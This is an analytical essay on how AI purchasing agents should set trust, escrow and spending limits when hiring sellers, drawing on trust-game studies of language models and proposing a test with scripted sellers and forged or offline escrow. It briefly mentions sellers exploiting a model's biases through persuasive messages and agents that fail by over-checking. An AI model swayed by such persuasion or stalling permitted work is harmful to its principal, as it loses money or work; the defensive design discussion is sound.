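*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured how much models expect strangers to return, rather than how much the models would risk. The researchers showed a model five past exchanges and had it predict what share of the money the next receiver would return. They used that prediction to generate five new exchanges for the model and repeated the process 30 times. Five exchanges are too few to outweigh a model's initial assumptions for long, so its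 predictions should drift towards those assumptions.

The study tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, in which receivers return 37% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Small differences matter because a sender loses money if receivers return less than a third. However, each model answered as an imagined researcher studying an experiment, so its answers may reveal more about what it has read of the trust game than about how it would treat a data cleaner.

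Averages can also hide how a model behaves. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), models mostly invested nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as half. An average of 50% could therefore come from an agent that invests everything with half of the strangers it meets and nothing with the rest.

### Does trust follow the safeguards?

A designer most needs to know whether an agent trusts more when a safeguard is present than when it is absent. The existing studies answer only parts of this question.

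Several tests vary the counterpart's record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less an agent paid to check a teammate's work. The more capable models cut their checks on a proven teammate by roughly 60% to 85%, while the smaller ones hardly reduced theirs. Agents that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on different invented documents about people who use AI. Documents for the "prosocial" copies described users who mostly wanted to help others, and those for the "antisocial" copies described users who mostly exploited others. The copies then played a trust game with $10. The table shows the average amount they sent after seeing a record of ten exchanges.

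| Counterpart and its record | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Person who returned plenty | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant who returned plenty | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device that returned plenty | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person who returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device that returned little | $5.40 | $7.19 |

A sender that cared only about money would trust the three counterparts that returned plenty and not the two that returned little. The antisocial copies correctly distrusted the stingy person but trusted the equally stingy device. The prosocial copies sent nothing after seeing three bad exchanges with a person but $4.30 after seeing all ten, so they trusted more when they had more evidence of cheating.

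Kumar and colleagues also marked some records as verified by the platform, but the copies still differed substantially. This condition changed only a label in the prompt, though, and gave the model nothing to verify. Many of the results also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1, but some of the details in the table did not.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) varies the safeguards in simulated markets for expert services. When liability forced experts to solve the customer's problem, every AI customer took part. Letting customers verify which service they had received worked no better than having no safeguard.

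The AI customers didn't consider whether an expert's profit margins gave it a reason to cheat. They entered the market when prices were low enough, and participation was higher than in comparable markets with people. Their decision to enter seems to have depended more on price than on protection from cheating.

None of these experiments included a forged safeguard or one that went offline. They show that models can respond to a counterpart's record and often respond to the wrong things, but they don't show that models trust more when safeguards work and less when they fail.

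### Trust and assurance

Some would object that an agent protected by escrow isn't trusting anyone. In *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), Yamagishi and Yamagishi distinguish trust, the expectation that someone will behave well out of goodwill, from assurance, the expectation that they will do so because cheating wouldn't benefit them.

With working escrow, a competent data cleaner makes $30 by delivering and an average of $5 by cheating, so a buyer can confidently hire it without believing anything good about its character. On this view, the infrastructure gives the buyer assurance but may not change how much the buyer trusts the cleaner.

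The seller's motive hardly matters when the agent is deciding whether to rely on the seller, and the threshold formula is the same either way. The buyer needs the dataset, and a seller that delivers to earn $30 is as useful as one that delivers out of honour.

The distinction does matter when the agent learns from the deal. Suppose a seller has delivered 50 times through escrow. A purely selfish seller would have done the same, so the record is good evidence that the seller can clean data but little evidence of whether it would take a prepaid $100 and not deliver. If the agent thought before those jobs that the seller was 50% likely to be honest without escrow, its estimate should still be about 50% when the escrow company goes offline. An agent should therefore record which safeguards applied to each past job, and give escrowed jobs little weight when it considers paying in advance without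 escrow.

### When weak enforcement helps the cheats

Enforcement may also change how trustworthy people are. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) combined a model with a laboratory experiment on contracts that were enforced only some of the time. People tended to honour the contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. They conclude that moderate enforcement "crowds out" trustworthiness.

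This could happen with the $100 job, for example. Suppose the buyer pays in advance and, if cheated, sometimes gets a full refund. Half the sellers are honest, and an honest seller makes $30.

| Chance of a refund | Buyer's trust threshold | Does the buyer hire sellers it knows nothing about? | Seller's average takings from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No | $100 |
| 40% | 55% | No | $60 |
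| 60% | 44% | Yes | $40 |
| 80% | 29% | Yes | $20 |

At a 40% refund rate, buyers still look for evidence of honesty, so unknown cheats get little work. At 60%, buyers feel safe enough to hire anyone, but a cheat makes $10 more than an honest seller. Other sellers may then start cheating too, and if fewer than 44% stay honest, buyers lose money. At 80%, cheating is no longer more profitable than honest selling.

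This process could also affect markets of software agents, because it only requires operators to copy whatever earns the most, without anyone's feelings changing. A buyer's agent should be wary of any safeguard that leads it to stop checking sellers but leaves cheating profitable.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* offers some indirect support for treating people and AI agents differently. Without safeguards, markets of people worked much better than markets of AI agents, because some people were honest or fair anyway. With liability, the AI markets worked better. Strong enforcement therefore seems more valuable when the other party is an AI agent, and it may crowd out less goodwill.

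Punishment can backfire among language models as well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents chose how much to pay into a shared pot and could spend money to punish each other. Across 11 models, those that spent the most on punishment saw contributions fall the furthest. This is a correlation, and falling contributions could have prompted some of the punishment. A fine from another player is also quite different from an escrow company's refusal to pay for missing work.

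### Estimating honesty and updating it

A trust policy should start with the probability that this seller will deliver on these terms. As before, the agent can treat the market's delivery rate as if it were the seller's record over ten jobs, then add the seller's actual results. In a market where 80% of jobs go well, a new seller starts with eight successes and two failures. One success raises the estimate to 82%, while one failure lowers it to 73%. After that failure, the seller needs four successes in a row to get back to 80%. *Trust Between AI Agents* also found that trust returned more slowly than it formed, which may not be a fault, since an estimate based on the seller's record recovers slowly too.

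Each past job should count in proportion to its size relative to the new job, up to a maximum of one. Under this rule, 300 successful $1 jobs count as three successes when the seller bids for a $100 job, and as 0.03 when it bids for a $10,000 job. This prevents a seller from using many small jobs to win a large advance.

This method suits late or careless work but penalizes theft too little. A new seller that stole its first payment would still score 73%, above the threshold for paying in advance. An agent that has good evidence of theft should stop prepaying that seller's principal.

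A language model shouldn't make the final decision by intuition. When shown a generous record from a user of an AI assistant, both kinds of model in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues predicted that sending $10 would return about $15, yet one kind sent $8.60 and the other $3.70. *SoK* also warns that a clever message can exploit a model's biases during a negotiation. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate repeatedly, tests a better method, in which the model reports feedback on each counterpart and a fixed statistical rule turns it into a trust score. A purchasing agent's thresholds and spending caps should likewise be set in ordinary code, so that a seller can't change them by persuading the model.

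### Jobs of $1, $100 and $10,000

Suppose jobs of every size have the same proportions as the $100 job, so the work is worth 1.5 times its price and costs the seller 70% of that price. The threshold for paying in advance is then 67% at every size. Differences between job sizes come from the cost of the safeguards and from whether the principal could survive the loss.

| | $1 job | $100 job | $10,000 job |
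|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of honesty | The market's delivery rate | The seller's similar jobs and the market's rate | The same, plus a confirmed principal that can afford a refund |
| How to pay | In advance, if delivery is more than 67% likely | Through escrow, unless delivery is about 98% likely without it | In ten stages of $1,000, each through escrow |
| Most that one seller's principal can hold, across all copies of the agent | $20 | $500 | $1,000 |
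| Checks | Inspect five of the first 20 results | Confirm the escrow and the seller's identity, and check a sample of rows | Independent review of each stage, and a person's approval |

These caps are examples, and a principal should choose its own. If a safeguard is offline, the agent recalculates without it and stays within its fallback limit.

For a $1 job, a $2 escrow fee would cost more than the work. If 80% of sellers deliver, paying in advance earns the buyer 20 cents on average, so the buyer can afford a 10-cent inspection only occasionally. Inspecting five of the first 20 results would cost 50 cents. If the seller had faked half of those 20, the inspections would catch at least one fake about 98% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose a "complexity floor", below which a task is too small and safe to justify elaborate negotiation and verification.

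For a $100 purchase, escrow with a $2 fee is worth using with all but the most reliable sellers, as long as the agent confirms the escrow first.

A $10,000 job can justify much more expensive checks than a $100 job. Suppose the seller is 80% likely to deliver and a $200 review catches half of all bad sellers before they get the money. The review prevents an average of $1,000 in losses on the $10,000 job, but only $10 on the $100 job.

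The average outcome is also a poor guide when one loss could cripple the principal. A common alternative is to compare logarithms of the principal's wealth, so that losing half of it counts as much as doubling it. On that basis, a principal with $50,000 should want at least a 70% chance of delivery before prepaying $10,000, and one with $12,000 should want at least 84%. Paying in stages avoids most of this problem if the buyer can check and use each part of the work separately.

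### Letting limits grow with the record

Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority" for agents that take on delegated work. Agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but for high-stakes tasks it gets access only when needed and only until the task ends. If its reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its permissions at once.

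The framework is sensible, but the paper only proposes it and doesn't test it. The paper also doesn't specify how quickly the limits should rise, which matters a lot when a seller may be behaving well only to qualify for a larger payment.

Suppose the buyer prepays a new seller $100 and doubles the limit after each success. The seller does seven jobs worth $12,700 in total, then takes $10,000 for the eighth and disappears. The buyer gained $6,350 from the earlier jobs, so it ends up $3,650 worse off.

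If the limit rises by only half each time, the seller must do 12 jobs worth about $25,700 before it can get $10,000 in advance. The buyer gains about $12,900 from those jobs, which more than covers the theft. If the limit grows by a factor of *g* after each job, the earlier jobs add up to about 1/(*g* − 1) times the current limit. The buyer gains half of that, so its past gains cover a theft if *g* is at most 1.5.

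This count is generous, because the buyer might have made the same gains with another seller. The seller also profits from the honest jobs, so slow growth doesn't remove its reason to cheat at the end. It only makes the buyer's overall experience with that seller tolerable. For large sums, the buyer still needs escrow or a stake.

The principal can use the same approach with its own purchasing agent by starting it on $1 jobs and letting it handle larger ones after it passes a suitable test.

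### A test with a fixed seller

The test should keep the seller the same and change only the safeguards. The seller is a script, like the receiver in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and delivers on a set share of jobs whatever the buyer does. The agent sees an accurate delivery rate from many similar prepaid jobs. It can also check any escrow account with the company that is supposed to run it.

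| State of the escrow | Seller delivers 10% of the time | Seller delivers 60% of the time | Seller delivers 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Refuse | Hire through escrow | Hire through escrow |
| Absent | Refuse | Refuse | Pay in advance |
| Forged | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Offline | Refuse | Wait | Pay in advance, within the fallback limit |

The seller that delivers 60% of the time is the most informative, because whether to hire it depends entirely on the escrow. On average, hiring it through working escrow earns $26, and paying it in advance loses $10. In the forged condition, the agent should refuse even the best seller's offer, since someone is evidently trying to steal the payment.

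Designers should test each combination with several descriptions of the seller, such as a person, a firm and an AI agent, and with several versions of the agent's instructions. The right answers stay the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour is an error. In earlier experiments, both kinds of variation caused large changes in behaviour. Designers should also repeat the test whenever they replace the model.

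With 200 runs for each of the 12 combinations, the measured hiring rates would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. That is enough to find a general tendency but not a rare weakness. An agent that rejects the same forged escrow 200 times could still accept it about 1.5% of the time, and it might accept a different forgery every time. Testing 50 kinds of forgery four times each would therefore be more useful than testing one kind 200 times.

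To find out whether safeguards improve honesty or crowd it out, the designer needs a second test with sellers that respond to what they can earn, because scripted sellers don't adapt. It is better to run the scripted test first. When sellers can adapt, a change in the agent's hiring could be a response either to the escrow or to the sellers' new behaviour.

An agent trusts too much if it hires the 60% seller without escrow, or hires it about as often with forged escrow as with real escrow. Hiring the 10% seller through working escrow is a milder case, costing $4 a job on average. The test should also run many copies at once, because an agent that keeps each payment below $100 still trusts too much if its copies together exceed the principal's cap.

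An agent trusts too little if it refuses the 60% seller after confirming that the escrow works, or refuses to prepay the 90% seller when there is no escrow. The second mistake costs $35 a job, more than three times the loss from prepaying the 60% seller. Still refusing sellers long after the escrow is back online is also a sign of too little trust.

The designer can't learn any of this from the overall hiring rate, because an agent that ignored the evidence and hired a random third of sellers would have the same average as one that correctly hired in four of the 12 combinations. The designer should instead subtract the agent's hiring rate for the 60% seller without escrow from its rate for the same seller with working escrow. A good agent's difference would be close to 100 percentage points, and replacing the working escrow with a forged one should bring it close to zero.
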